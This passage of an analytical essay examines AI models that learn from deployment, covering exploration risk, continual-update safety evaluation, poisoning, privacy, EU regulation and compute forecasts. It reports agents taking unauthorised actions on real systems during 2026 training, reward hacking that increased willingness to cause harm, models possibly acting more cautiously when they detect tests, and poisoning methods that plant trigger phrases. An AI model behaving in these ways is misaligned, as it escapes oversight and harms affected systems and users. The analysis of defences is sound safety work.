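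The accounting agent would also need more trials, even though trials are riskier in this kind of work. If a method makes no mistakes in *n* independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, the agent would have to make about 30,000 payments without an error.

### What the logs leave out

A deployed model produces a huge record of its work even without deliberate exploration. But that record has selection bias, because it includes only the requests users chose to make and the actions the model already takes.

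Users' requests are spread very unevenly across fields. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million tool calls from its customers' agents. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Counting tool calls gives extra weight to long coding jobs, which involve many calls, but a model that learned from this traffic would still get far more practice at coding than at, say, customer service.

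Users also stop bringing work that the model does badly. Suppose an agent fails at 60% of its 1,000 monthly spreadsheet requests and 5% of its 9,000 other requests, for an overall failure rate of 10.5%. If most of the spreadsheet users give up and only 100 of their requests remain, the overall rate falls to 5.6% even though the agent hasn't improved. It also has fewer chances to learn about spreadsheets.

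YouTube's method gives extra weight to choices that the old system rarely made, but it can't do this for choices the system never made, because even a huge log contains no examples of them. Google deliberately supplied some of the missing examples by reserving places for little-watched videos.

Human oversight also leaves gaps in the log. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. If the user rejects a command, the log records the rejection but not whether the command would have worked. Rejections are still useful feedback, but people supervise complex work less closely. In Anthropic's sample, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. The log may therefore contain fewer corrections for complex tasks, where the agent needs them most.

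### The 2026 training pauses

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after their agents acted on real computer systems without authorisation. The main incidents happened during testing or training, not during work for customers.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for release. At the time, OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned RL run while it ran smaller ones to check how the model behaved. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored.

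Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Most of its RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation around its training.

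Condon's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* reports that OpenAI paused training again in September and expected to need further pauses. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI calling this "the responsible approach" given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Agents now practise on a stored copy of web material instead of live sites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

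These events suggest that developers can't yet safely let a frontier model explore with open access to the world. An agent that tries unexpected actions will sometimes try ones that nobody authorised. If such an action gets the job done, the reward makes the agent more likely to repeat it. Anthropic tested a related danger by training a model on 80 environments in which it could get rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model was much more willing to take harmful actions to complete its tasks than the version without this training. A bad trial can therefore do lasting damage through what the model learns from it, as well as through its immediate effects.

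OpenAI's decision doesn't rule out learning from deployment. A released version can work for customers within the permissions they give it, and the developer can train the next version offline on the logs. But if the developer releases only versions that stick to tested behaviour, the logs will contain little exploration. Practice on a stored website is also limited, because an agent can read a shop's product page but can't find out whether the parcel arrives. OpenAI evidently accepts this, because it thinks live access isn't necessary for training or for most testing.

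### Safer ways to explore

One remedy is a conservative policy, which departs from its usual behaviour only when the evidence is strong. In the bandit example, A's true success rate is probably between 60% and 78%, while B's could be anywhere from about 15% to 85% because the agent has tried B only four times. A standard way to explore is to be optimistic, which means comparing the high ends of these ranges and trying B. A conservative agent compares the low ends and stays with A. It avoids bad surprises by exploring very little.

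Developers can also try a new behaviour on a few users first and expand the trial if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from common mistakes, but small trials are bad at finding rare ones. If a new version makes a serious mistake in one job out of 1,000, a first stage of 100 jobs has less than a 10% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 jobs. Checks before release may not catch the mistakes that small trials miss. Anthropic acknowledged that its incidents revealed more severe misalignment than its pre-release audits had led it to expect.

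Reversible actions limit the harm from a failed trial. An agent can save an email as a draft, or hold a payment for a day so that someone can cancel it. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, only 0.8% of calls seemed irreversible, and 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. But a long job involves many calls. If irreversible calls occur at random, 55% of jobs with 100 calls will include at least one, though the real share is probably lower because such calls tend to cluster in certain kinds of work. Reversible actions can also teach an agent less, since a draft email doesn't show how the customer would have replied.

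Some users might agree to test an experimental version, perhaps for a discount, but they may not resemble ordinary customers. The same may be true of the people who give DeepSeek their session records. Volunteers also can't consent on behalf of everyone else an agent might affect. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

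A developer's own employees are the easiest testers to find, and they can report problems in detail. However, they mostly do software and research work, which leaves out much of what customers do. Internal use also carries risk, and OpenAI's September pause covered both internal use and training.

### Robots that practise with human correction

Robots provide a good example of learning from single attempts in the real world, because nobody can reset a crumpled shirt to exactly its earlier position. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then improved through rounds of practice:

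1. The robot attempts the job, and people record whether it succeeded. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value function learns to predict how much longer the job will take.
3. The system uses these predictions to label each action as good or bad. If the robot had 60 seconds of work left, and five seconds later it has only 50, it has gained five seconds on the prediction. Actions by the operator always count as good.
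4. The model trains on all the data with these labels in its input. When it goes back to work, the system asks it for "good" actions.

The value function replaces the group, and the label lets the model learn from bad attempts without copying them. Each round restarts from the pretrained model and uses all the data so far, because the team found that this prevented the model from drifting.

Practice more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour on varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, hourly output rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each, all without corrections. For boxes, each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. In a stricter test, a robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position that often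 led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so the practice took at most 67 hours. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

These results show that a model can learn a lot from about a thousand real attempts when failure does little harm and is easy to recognise. But people still had to judge the results, correct mistakes and set up the next attempt. Amin and colleagues describe the robots' exploration as "largely greedy", since new solutions came only from random variation and operators stepping in. They consider this reasonable when the robot already does roughly the right thing. If people always folded the sleeves first in demonstrations, a robot would be unlikely to discover a faster order unless an operator showed it one.

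## Testing and protecting a model that keeps changing

Physical Intelligence's robots learned in rounds, so people could test each version before it went back to work. Safety testing of language models also relies on a pause before deployment. The developer freezes the model, and evaluators check, for example, whether it will help someone write malware. Users then get the same weights that the evaluators tested, so the results stay valid until the next release.

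Frequent updates remove that pause. Suppose a full safety evaluation takes 30 days and the developer updates the model every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer. By the time the evaluation is finished, the developer will have updated the model 30 × 24 / 5 = 144 times since the version being tested.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes what could go wrong when a model keeps learning after it is tested, even if nobody attacks it. In its example, an imaginary coding assistant passes its tests and then learns from users for six months. It gets better at exploiting software flaws by talking to security researchers, so it can now do more than the tests showed. Users who object to its refusals usually have a good reason, so it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise conversations that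 look like tests and behave more cautiously in them.

Refusals seem especially likely to weaken because users' feedback leaves out the people who are harmed when a model helps with something it should have refused. Suppose 1,000 users object to a refusal and 990 of them are honest. If the model complies, all 1,000 are satisfied, including the ten who want to break into someone else's computer.

Every cycle of Cursor's method ends with a fixed set of weights that Cursor can save and test. The piece also argues that continual learning leaves no natural boundary between versions, which is too strong a claim for this method. Cursor's difficulty is that it produces 1,752 versions a year.

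### Can small changes add up?

Automatic tests before every update can catch sudden damage, but they can miss a slow decline. In a made-up example, a model starts by refusing 98% of harmful requests, and each update lowers that rate by 0.05 percentage points.

| Updates since the full evaluation | Harmful requests refused | Change from previous version | Change from evaluated version |
|---|---|---|---|
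| 1 | 97.95% | −0.05 points | −0.05 points |
| 48 (10 days) | 95.6% | −0.05 points | −2.4 points |
| 144 (30 days) | 90.8% | −0.05 points | −7.2 points |

If the developer tests each version on 1,000 fresh requests, two equally good versions will typically differ by about 0.6 percentage points by chance. A drop of 0.05 points is too small for this test to detect, so every update passes. The drops add up, and after a month the model helps with 9.2% of harmful requests instead of 2%.

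The developer can fix this by comparing each version with the fully evaluated one instead of its predecessor. A drop of 7.2 points is easy to see. But this works only for behaviour the tests cover, and adding tests causes more false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of failing a harmless update, 64% of harmless updates will fail at least one.

Tests also become less reliable the more they are used. A developer that keeps only the updates that pass will, over hundreds of cycles, favour models that are good at those tests. If the test conversations get into the training data, the model can learn the answers directly. Transformer reported that the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos that machine learning students are taught that mixing training and testing is "almost a sin". The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers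 can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, addresses part of the problem by having signatories promise not to train on outside evaluators' tests without permission.

### Limits, intervals and rollback

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting a maximum distance between the current model and the evaluated one, and evaluating the model again if it exceeds that distance. The limit has to apply to the total distance from the evaluated model because updates of the same size can add up to very different totals. If each update moves the weights by one unit, 144 updates in random directions leave the model about 12 units away, while 144 in the same direction leave it 144 units away.

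Distance between weights is a poor guide to safety. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, adding noise to only eight rows of one matrix cut a model's accuracy to zero. It would be better to use KL divergence to measure how much the model's answers to a fixed set of requests have changed. Even this can miss rare problems, because a complete change in one answer out of 10,000 barely affects the average.

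Another suggestion is to look inside the model. If researchers knew that, say, 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check after every update that all 50 still worked, and might find a problem before the model's behaviour changed. The piece compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected. But researchers don't yet have mature tools for tracking such features through training, and a model could keep all 50 while learning a way around them.

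A developer could also keep the part responsible for safety separate and frozen. For example, a second model that never learns from users could check the first model's actions. Evaluators would need to test the second model's weights only once, but the first model might later produce harmful actions unlike any in those tests.

The safest option is to release only versions that have passed a full evaluation. If each evaluation takes 30 days and they run one after another, this allows about 12 releases a year instead of 1,752. Training could continue during the evaluations, but users would be reacting to a version at least 144 updates behind the one in training, which brings back the problems of learning from old data.

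A compromise is to run quick checks on every update and a full evaluation each month. Just before each full evaluation finishes, the latest available results are for a version that is 60 days, or 288 updates, old. Results that old may be acceptable for an autocomplete model, but they're much harder to justify for an agent that can break into computers.

When something goes wrong, the developer can return to a saved version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If one of 288 updates caused the problem, the developer can test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the cause, and repeat. This finds the faulty update in at most nine tests. But a gradual decline has no single faulty update, so the developer may have to return to a version from weeks earlier and lose the useful learning since then. The developer also needs a record of the data used in each update, or it may train the model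 on the same bad data again.

The Oxford Martin piece leaves notes out of its argument because lessons kept in notes are easier to correct than lessons in the weights. But notes can also make an evaluation out of date. If an agent writes "this customer's staff are authorised to attack test servers", the note could weaken its refusals as much as a change to the weights would. The damage would probably be limited to one customer, and a reviewer could find the note, but evaluators should still test agents both with realistic notes and without any.

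### Poisoning

The problems so far can arise from ordinary use. In poisoning, someone deliberately teaches the model bad behaviour.

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft took it offline within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of the worst posts required no learning, because they came from a feature that let users tell Tay to repeat what they said. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in the system, but never published a full account of how Tay learned from its conversations.

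Tay shows that some users will try to corrupt a public chatbot, but it's weak evidence about modern training. Today's developers normally collect many users' reactions, filter them and train on large batches, so one conversation has little effect.

A large amount of honest data offers limited protection against poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added malicious documents to the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. The number needed hardly changed with model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the same holds for live feedback, a developer can't dilute an attack by attracting more honest users.

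*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack in a setting closer to learning from deployment. A single user who could only write prompts and rate the answers planted false facts and insecure coding habits, which persisted after the model trained on the ratings. The experiment didn't include the defences of a large commercial service, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

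Poisoning is also hard to detect. If the bad behaviour appears only after a certain phrase, the model will pass every test that doesn't contain the phrase. A developer can limit how much any one account influences an update, but an attacker can open many accounts. The developer can also train only on interactions with verified customers, but then the model has less experience to learn from.

### Whose work can a developer use?

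Permission requirements further limit how much experience developers can train on. Under its terms in late 2025, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but it didn't train on data from business accounts or its API unless the customer agreed. Anthropic changed its consumer terms that year to let it train on chats and coding sessions from users who allowed it, but the change didn't apply to business accounts. Google similarly distinguished between its consumer Gemini app and its Workspace products for organisations.

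Suppose a developer has a million sessions, of which 700,000 come from businesses that haven't opted in. If a third of the personal users opt out, the developer can learn from about 200,000 sessions. Which sessions are missing matters more than the fivefold reduction. People may use personal accounts to plan holidays or do homework, while the work that Patel wants models to learn, such as running a company's accounts, mostly happens in business accounts.

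Some businesses will opt in, particularly if they get a better model in return. But even a willing customer's emails contain information about clients and colleagues who never agreed to share it.

A business also has good reason to refuse to let a developer train on its sessions. Suppose a bank uses an agent to prepare an unannounced takeover, and the developer trains the shared model on the session. Language models sometimes memorise unusual text and repeat it, so if an analyst at a rival bank asks which companies might be bought soon, the answer could include the target's name. Removing names before training helps, but a description such as "the only Danish maker of insulin pens" still identifies a company.

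Training a separate adapter for each company would prevent its secrets from leaking to other customers, but those customers would miss lessons that could have helped them. The developer could instead share one model, limit how far any one customer's data can move the weights, and add random noise to each update. This technique, called differential privacy, reduces leaks and makes poisoning harder. But it conflicts with Patel's hope that models will learn a lot from each event, because it limits how much the model can learn from any single customer.

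Deleting a user's influence from the model is even harder. If a customer uses her right to erasure under EU law 90 days after her session, a model updated every five hours will have had 432 updates since then. To remove her influence exactly, the developer would have to go back to the version before her session and redo all 432 updates without her data. With online RL, even that wouldn't remove it completely, because later users were reacting to versions that had already learned from her.

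Developers can also train a model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. This is cheaper, but it's hard to prove that no trace of the data remains. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. So a developer can't assume that deleting its logs is enough.

### How the law treats a modified model

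The EU's AI Act allows for systems that keep learning. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must pass an assessment before sale and another after any "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes an exception for changes caused by learning, if the company determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, the company must also describe the changes in its technical documentation.

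That exception suits a system that retrains each month on the same kind of data and stays within stated limits. It's much harder to apply to a general agent, because nobody can list in advance what millions of users will teach it.

Even narrow systems raise difficult cases. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the regulation think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to decide when to raise an alarm. A planned update makes the first system more accurate, but the alarms get worse because the scores no longer mean what they did. Neither system has undergone a "substantial modification" under the Act. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for systems classified by their use and August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to Barnes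 & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

Different rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to its own model after pretraining begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that makes 1,752 updates a year therefore doesn't have to register each one as a new model, but it has to assess risks continuously if its model is among the most advanced.

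A company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on that developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission expected few companies to reach that threshold. Cursor seems to have passed it with Composer 2.5, since 85% of the total compute went into additional training, nearly six times as much as the original model took. It's less clear how regulators would count many small updates. If they added the updates together, and each used 0.01% of the original compute, a company that updated its model every five hours would pass the threshold in just under two years.

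The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* comes closest to the compromise described above. Signatories run light evaluations at points they can set by time or training compute. If a deliberate change would materially alter the model's capabilities or behaviour, they must finish a full risk assessment before releasing it. For their most capable models, they also update their risk report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or another exemption applies.

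The code covers models whose capabilities "have changed", so it can apply to accumulated drift as well as to a single large update. But developers have to notice the drift first, and they also make the initial judgement about whether an update is material. They have a reason not to dismiss a change as immaterial too readily, because the Commission has been able to fine them for breaching the underlying obligations since August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

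Developers' safety policies focus on dangerous capabilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and reports commitments to check whether models are close to thresholds such as the ability to help develop biological weapons. Anthropic's 2024 policy addressed gradual change by requiring a full assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Six months made sense when new versions were rare. If a model were updated every five hours, that interval would allow about 876 updates between assessments, so a limit on how much the model's behaviour has changed would work better than a time limit.

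## How far deployment experience could extend the gains

Nobody has published the measurements needed to estimate how much a developer's models would improve if the developer had permission to train on its customers' sessions and could test every update properly. The following model is therefore only illustrative, but it shows which assumptions matter most.

The model keeps the earlier assumption that every tenfold increase in RL brings the same gain, which we can call one step. If live rollouts are as numerous and as useful as the laboratory's, adding them doubles the total, and a doubling is worth log₁₀ 2, or 0.30 steps. More generally:

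extra gain = log₁₀ [ (laboratory rollouts + *v* × live rollouts) / laboratory rollouts ]

Here *v* is the value of a live rollout relative to a laboratory one. In the table, *v* is 1, live use grows 8-fold a year, and laboratory RL grows 5-fold a year, as it might after the compute crossover.

| Years | Laboratory | Live | Total | Extra gain in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
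| 1 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 25 | 64 | 89 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 125 | 512 | 637 | 0.71 |

Ord estimates in *How well does RL scale* that raising a model's score on the AIME mathematics contest from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL, so each tenfold step adds an average of 15 points. At that rate, the 0.55 steps from two years of live use would add about 8 points. Ord also estimates that ten times as much RL helps about as much as letting the model write three times as many reasoning tokens, so 0.55 steps would help about as much as letting it write a little under twice as many.

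This gain is useful but offsets only part of the slowdown. In the earlier example, RL compute grew 100-fold a year before the crossover and 5-fold a year afterwards. Over two years, that slowdown means 2.6 fewer steps, and live use would make up for about a fifth of them.

### How much compute goes to users

Patel estimates that laboratories use 30–50% of their compute for inference (running models rather than developing them), and thinks it is a waste that this compute does so little to improve the models. His range looks about right. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024.

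Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Serving free users might add another 7 percentage points.

These shares aren't fully comparable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute when cloud companies serve its models to their own customers, while OpenAI didn't before 2026. OpenAI's share therefore leaves out some use of its models.

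Inference uses far more compute than the rollouts in a final RL run. Consider a developer that has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for inference and 60 for R&D. Epoch AI found that 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which here would be about 6 units. If half of that is RL, and rollouts take 44% of the RL compute, as they did at Xiaomi, the rollouts use about 1.3 units, and inference uses about 30 times as much.

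However, much of it is unusable. In the earlier example about permissions, a developer could train on only one session in five. If one in six of those sessions ends with a clear enough result to learn from, the thirtyfold advantage disappears. Equal starting amounts are therefore plausible, but the true ratio could easily be ten times higher or lower.

### Could live use grow faster than laboratory RL?

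The 5-fold assumption for laboratory RL matches the growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 5-fold a year. The assumption may be too high for the next few years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. OpenAI has also been adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole, according to Epoch AI, and it can't increase its share forever.

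The 8-fold assumption for live use is less certain. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the number of tokens AI companies process grows about 10-fold a year, but the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows only 3.4-fold. Capacity for agents' work may grow somewhat faster, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that it grew 4.6-fold in a year. Use can outgrow capacity for a while if developers serve smaller models or move chips from research to serving.

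Anthropic did the opposite, raising its spending on serving customers 2.3-fold in a year and its spending on training, research and internal use about 5-fold. Its revenue rose 14-fold, so the number of tokens it served probably grew much faster than its spending on serving them. If live use grew only 3.4-fold a year while laboratory RL grew 5-fold, the extra gain would shrink from 0.30 steps to 0.17 after two years. If live use grew 10-fold a year instead, the extra gain would reach 0.70.

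The number of rollouts also grows more slowly than the number of tokens if jobs get longer. If the average job doubles in length every year, an 8-fold annual increase in tokens brings only a 4-fold annual increase in rollouts.

### Who pays for the training?

Customers pay for the live rollouts, but the developer still has to pay for grading them and updating the weights, which made up 56% of the cost of RL at Xiaomi. At that rate, training on the 64 units of live rollouts in the second year would cost as much as 36 units of laboratory RL, so the developer's RL budget would have to rise from 25 units to 61.

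If the budget stayed at 25 and the developer used it all on live rollouts, it could train on about 44 units. The extra gain would be 0.25 steps, however fast live use grew. Learning from deployment therefore reduces the compute each rollout takes, but total compute still limits RL after the crossover. To gain much more than 0.25 steps, the developer has to select the sessions the model learns most from.

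### What one outcome can teach

One way to measure what a session teaches is by the information in its outcome. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord points out that a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average information is:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

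The outcome of a task, success or failure, provides the most information, one bit, when both are equally likely. A laboratory can choose tasks of about that difficulty, but few customers would keep using an agent that failed half the time. At a 95% success rate, each outcome provides 0.29 bits, and at 99% it provides 0.08.

Noisy verdicts carry even less information. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time but one verdict in five is wrong, each verdict carries about 0.056 bits, or an eighteenth of the 1-bit maximum. In the next table, a rollout's value is the information it provides. The table also adds two cases where live rollouts are worth more than laboratory ones.

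| Value of a live rollout | Extra gain now | Extra gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.056 (95% success, noisy verdicts) | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.29 (95% success, reliable verdicts) | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 1.42 |

The range is wide, but the logarithm limits it. If each live rollout were ten times as valuable, the gain after two years would be less than three times as large.

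The information is also concentrated in a few sessions. In 1,000 sessions with a 95% success rate, the 50 failures contain about three-quarters of the information. A developer that could reliably find the failures, and kept some successes for comparison, could get most of the information with a small fraction of the training.

Ord notes that these calculations give a ceiling on what a model could learn, that a score for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. A written correction can also carry far more information than a verdict of success or failure. He estimates that a token of ordinary text provides about 3 bits late in pretraining. At that rate, a 20-token correction contains around 60 bits, although many of them would concern the user's choice of words rather than the agent's mistake.

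### Tasks no laboratory has built

Live rollouts may be more useful than laboratory ones because they cover a wider range of work. Ord suspects that RL makes models much better at the tasks developers choose to train on but does little for other tasks. He cites Google DeepMind's early game-playing systems as a precedent. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and an agent that was superhuman at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child.

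If that's right, a lab with thousands of coding environments but none for a task like settling a dead person's estate would learn more from its first hundred sessions on estates than from another hundred coding attempts. The advantage would grow if the lab ran short of good tasks and had to repeat old ones.

But a model won't learn as much from its millionth session on estates as from its first. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. If the useful part of live experience grows only with the square root of the number of rollouts, the 64 units in the second year count as 8, and the extra gain is 0.12 steps, less than half of what it was at the start.

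The value of deployment experience depends heavily on how varied it is. A coding product might gain less from having ten times as many programmers using it than from its existing users giving it different kinds of work.

### The missing curve

No published curve relates a frontier model's capability to how much deployment experience it has learned from. The closest evidence from a product is Jackson and colleagues' chart of Composer's score rising over successive versions. But the chart shows a training score, counts versions instead of user feedback, and has no formula that would predict the next tenfold increase. Dong and colleagues' text games showed gains over repeated rounds of deployment, but only for very small models and a few rounds.

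The curve for laboratory RL isn't well established either. Ord worked from OpenAI's charts of mathematics scores, and the first chart had no numbers on its horizontal axis. Patel notes that this kind of training, unlike pretraining, has no well-fitted public trend. The assumption of equal gains per tenfold increase could therefore be wrong for both kinds of rollout.

A large developer could measure the effect of live use by training one copy of a model with a tenth of its usable live rollouts and another with all of them, on top of the same laboratory RL. If live and laboratory rollouts were equal in number and value, the second copy would have a small but measurable lead of 0.26 steps, or about 4 points on a test like the AIME. Developers may have run such tests privately and have good commercial reasons not to publish the results.

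### Forecasts that rely on learning from deployment

Patel expects deployment experience to be the main way that AI improves by the end of 2027. Suppose, in the model, that a developer starts training on live rollouts at the end of 2026. A year later, its laboratory RL has grown from 1 unit to 5, which brings 0.70 steps. For 8 units of live use to add another 0.70 steps, each live rollout would have to be worth 2.5 laboratory rollouts. That is conceivable, but for Patel to be right, live use would also have to contribute more than pretraining and better algorithms do.

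He also suggests that "dreaming", or practice in a self-made simulation of the job, could become a fourth scaling axis alongside pretraining, RL and thinking for longer. If every live job led to ten useful practice attempts, *v* could rise towards 10. But the practice would compete with laboratory RL for the developer's own compute.

Patel's boldest forecast is a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes him as saying that a model that combined what all its copies learned at work might quickly become superintelligent, "even if there's no more algorithmic progress". This would need a strong feedback loop in which a better model attracts more use and learns more from it.

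Suppose every step of improvement triples live use, and all learning comes from live use. An initial gain of 0.30 steps then raises use by 39%, which brings another 0.14 steps, and so on, with the total approaching 0.58 steps. The gains would grow without limit only if every step multiplied use by at least ten, and even then the supply of chips would soon limit use. Faster learning from each job could change this, but it would probably require the algorithmic progress that the forecast leaves out.

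By December 2025, Patel himself expected diminishing returns. He thought continual learning would improve gradually, as in-context learning has since GPT-3, and might take another five to ten years to reach human level.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the developer instead updates its models every month and then every week, before AI systems that speed up research find a better method during 2027. This description comes from a comment on Patel's December essay, apparently by one of the scenario's writers, who still expects something like this, but later.

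The comment also argues that a group of AI agents could learn faster than people even if the agents learn much less from each example. Suppose a job takes a person two years to learn and an AI system needs 1,000 times as much experience. Twenty thousand copies could gather those 2,000 years of experience in about five weeks. The argument is a good one when many copies can do the job at once and get quick feedback. The comment concedes that it fails for something like winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars.

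The scenario doesn't depend on unusually fast growth in compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's total compute will grow about 3.4-fold a year, more slowly than laboratory RL grows in the model above.

Ord's estimates lead to a far more sceptical forecast. He calculates that matching the improvement between GPT generations, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take about a million times as much RL, or six tenfold steps. If laboratory RL grew 5-fold a year, that would take about eight and a half years. Adding live rollouts of equal value would shorten this to a little over six and a half years, but only if live use grew a millionfold. Ord's essay doesn't discuss learning from deployment, and better algorithms could change the figures a lot. But on these assumptions, more experience alone wouldn't restore the old pace of improvement.

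### The developer's own research

A developer's own employees are the easiest users to learn from. The developer owns the logs of their work and can often rerun an experiment with one change.

Internal use produces much less data than public use. If 3,000 employees each start 20 sessions a day, they produce 15 million sessions in a working year. A chatbot with a billion users who each start one session a day would match that in about 22 minutes. Internal sessions may be longer and come with better feedback, but they cover a much narrower range of work.

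They could still matter more than the number of sessions suggests. A research agent that found a way to get the same results from half as much RL would bring 0.30 steps, as much as adding all the live rollouts at the start of the model. Every later run would benefit too. The agent's skill wouldn't have to transfer to other jobs, because the gain would come from what it discovers.

Anthropic seems to be betting on something like this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, describes the core of the company's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to improve AI. That could happen without learning from deployment, since a model with frozen weights can also run experiments. Training on the records of those experiments would add to the effect. However, experiments take time and compute, so adding more agents wouldn't speed up research in proportion.

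### Would more users bring a lasting lead?

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel argues that learning from deployment would make a lead more valuable. The best model would attract more difficult work and more feedback, which would improve it further. Eight months earlier, he had expected competition to stay fierce. He pointed out that supposed advantages in the past, such as data from chatbot users, had done little to keep rivals behind, and he thought other laboratories would soon copy any breakthrough.

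The model's results favour his earlier view. Suppose two developers do the same amount of laboratory RL, but one has three times as much live use. (In Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, the largest of the five developers had about 2.8 times as much compute as the smallest.) The developer with more use starts 0.30 steps ahead. After two years it's 0.39 steps ahead, and its rival reaches the same level five or six months later. The delay never grows much beyond that, because both developers keep learning and each extra rollout adds less.

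A half-year lead is valuable in this industry, and it would last as long as the leader's advantage in users. But it's similar to existing gaps. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. A rival could also narrow the gap by training on the leader's outputs or hiring its researchers.

A developer could be tempted to protect its lead by releasing models sooner. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February but didn't release it to the public until June. If models learned mainly from users, that delay would deprive the model of four months of experience. A month-long safety evaluation would also be harder to justify when a competitor was already learning from its customers.

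Patel expects developers to compete for data as well. They might charge less to customers who let them train on difficult, valuable work, and withhold their best models from those who refuse. This would ease the shortage of business sessions, though customers with the most sensitive work would presumably be the last to agree.

Private learning could help a developer keep customers even if it gave the developer no general lead over competitors. A company that had spent a year teaching an agent its habits would have to start again with another supplier, which Patel compares to firing an employee who has months of experience. Switching is easier if the agent keeps what it learned in notes, because another model can read them. A customer can't transfer an adapter to a different model in the same way.

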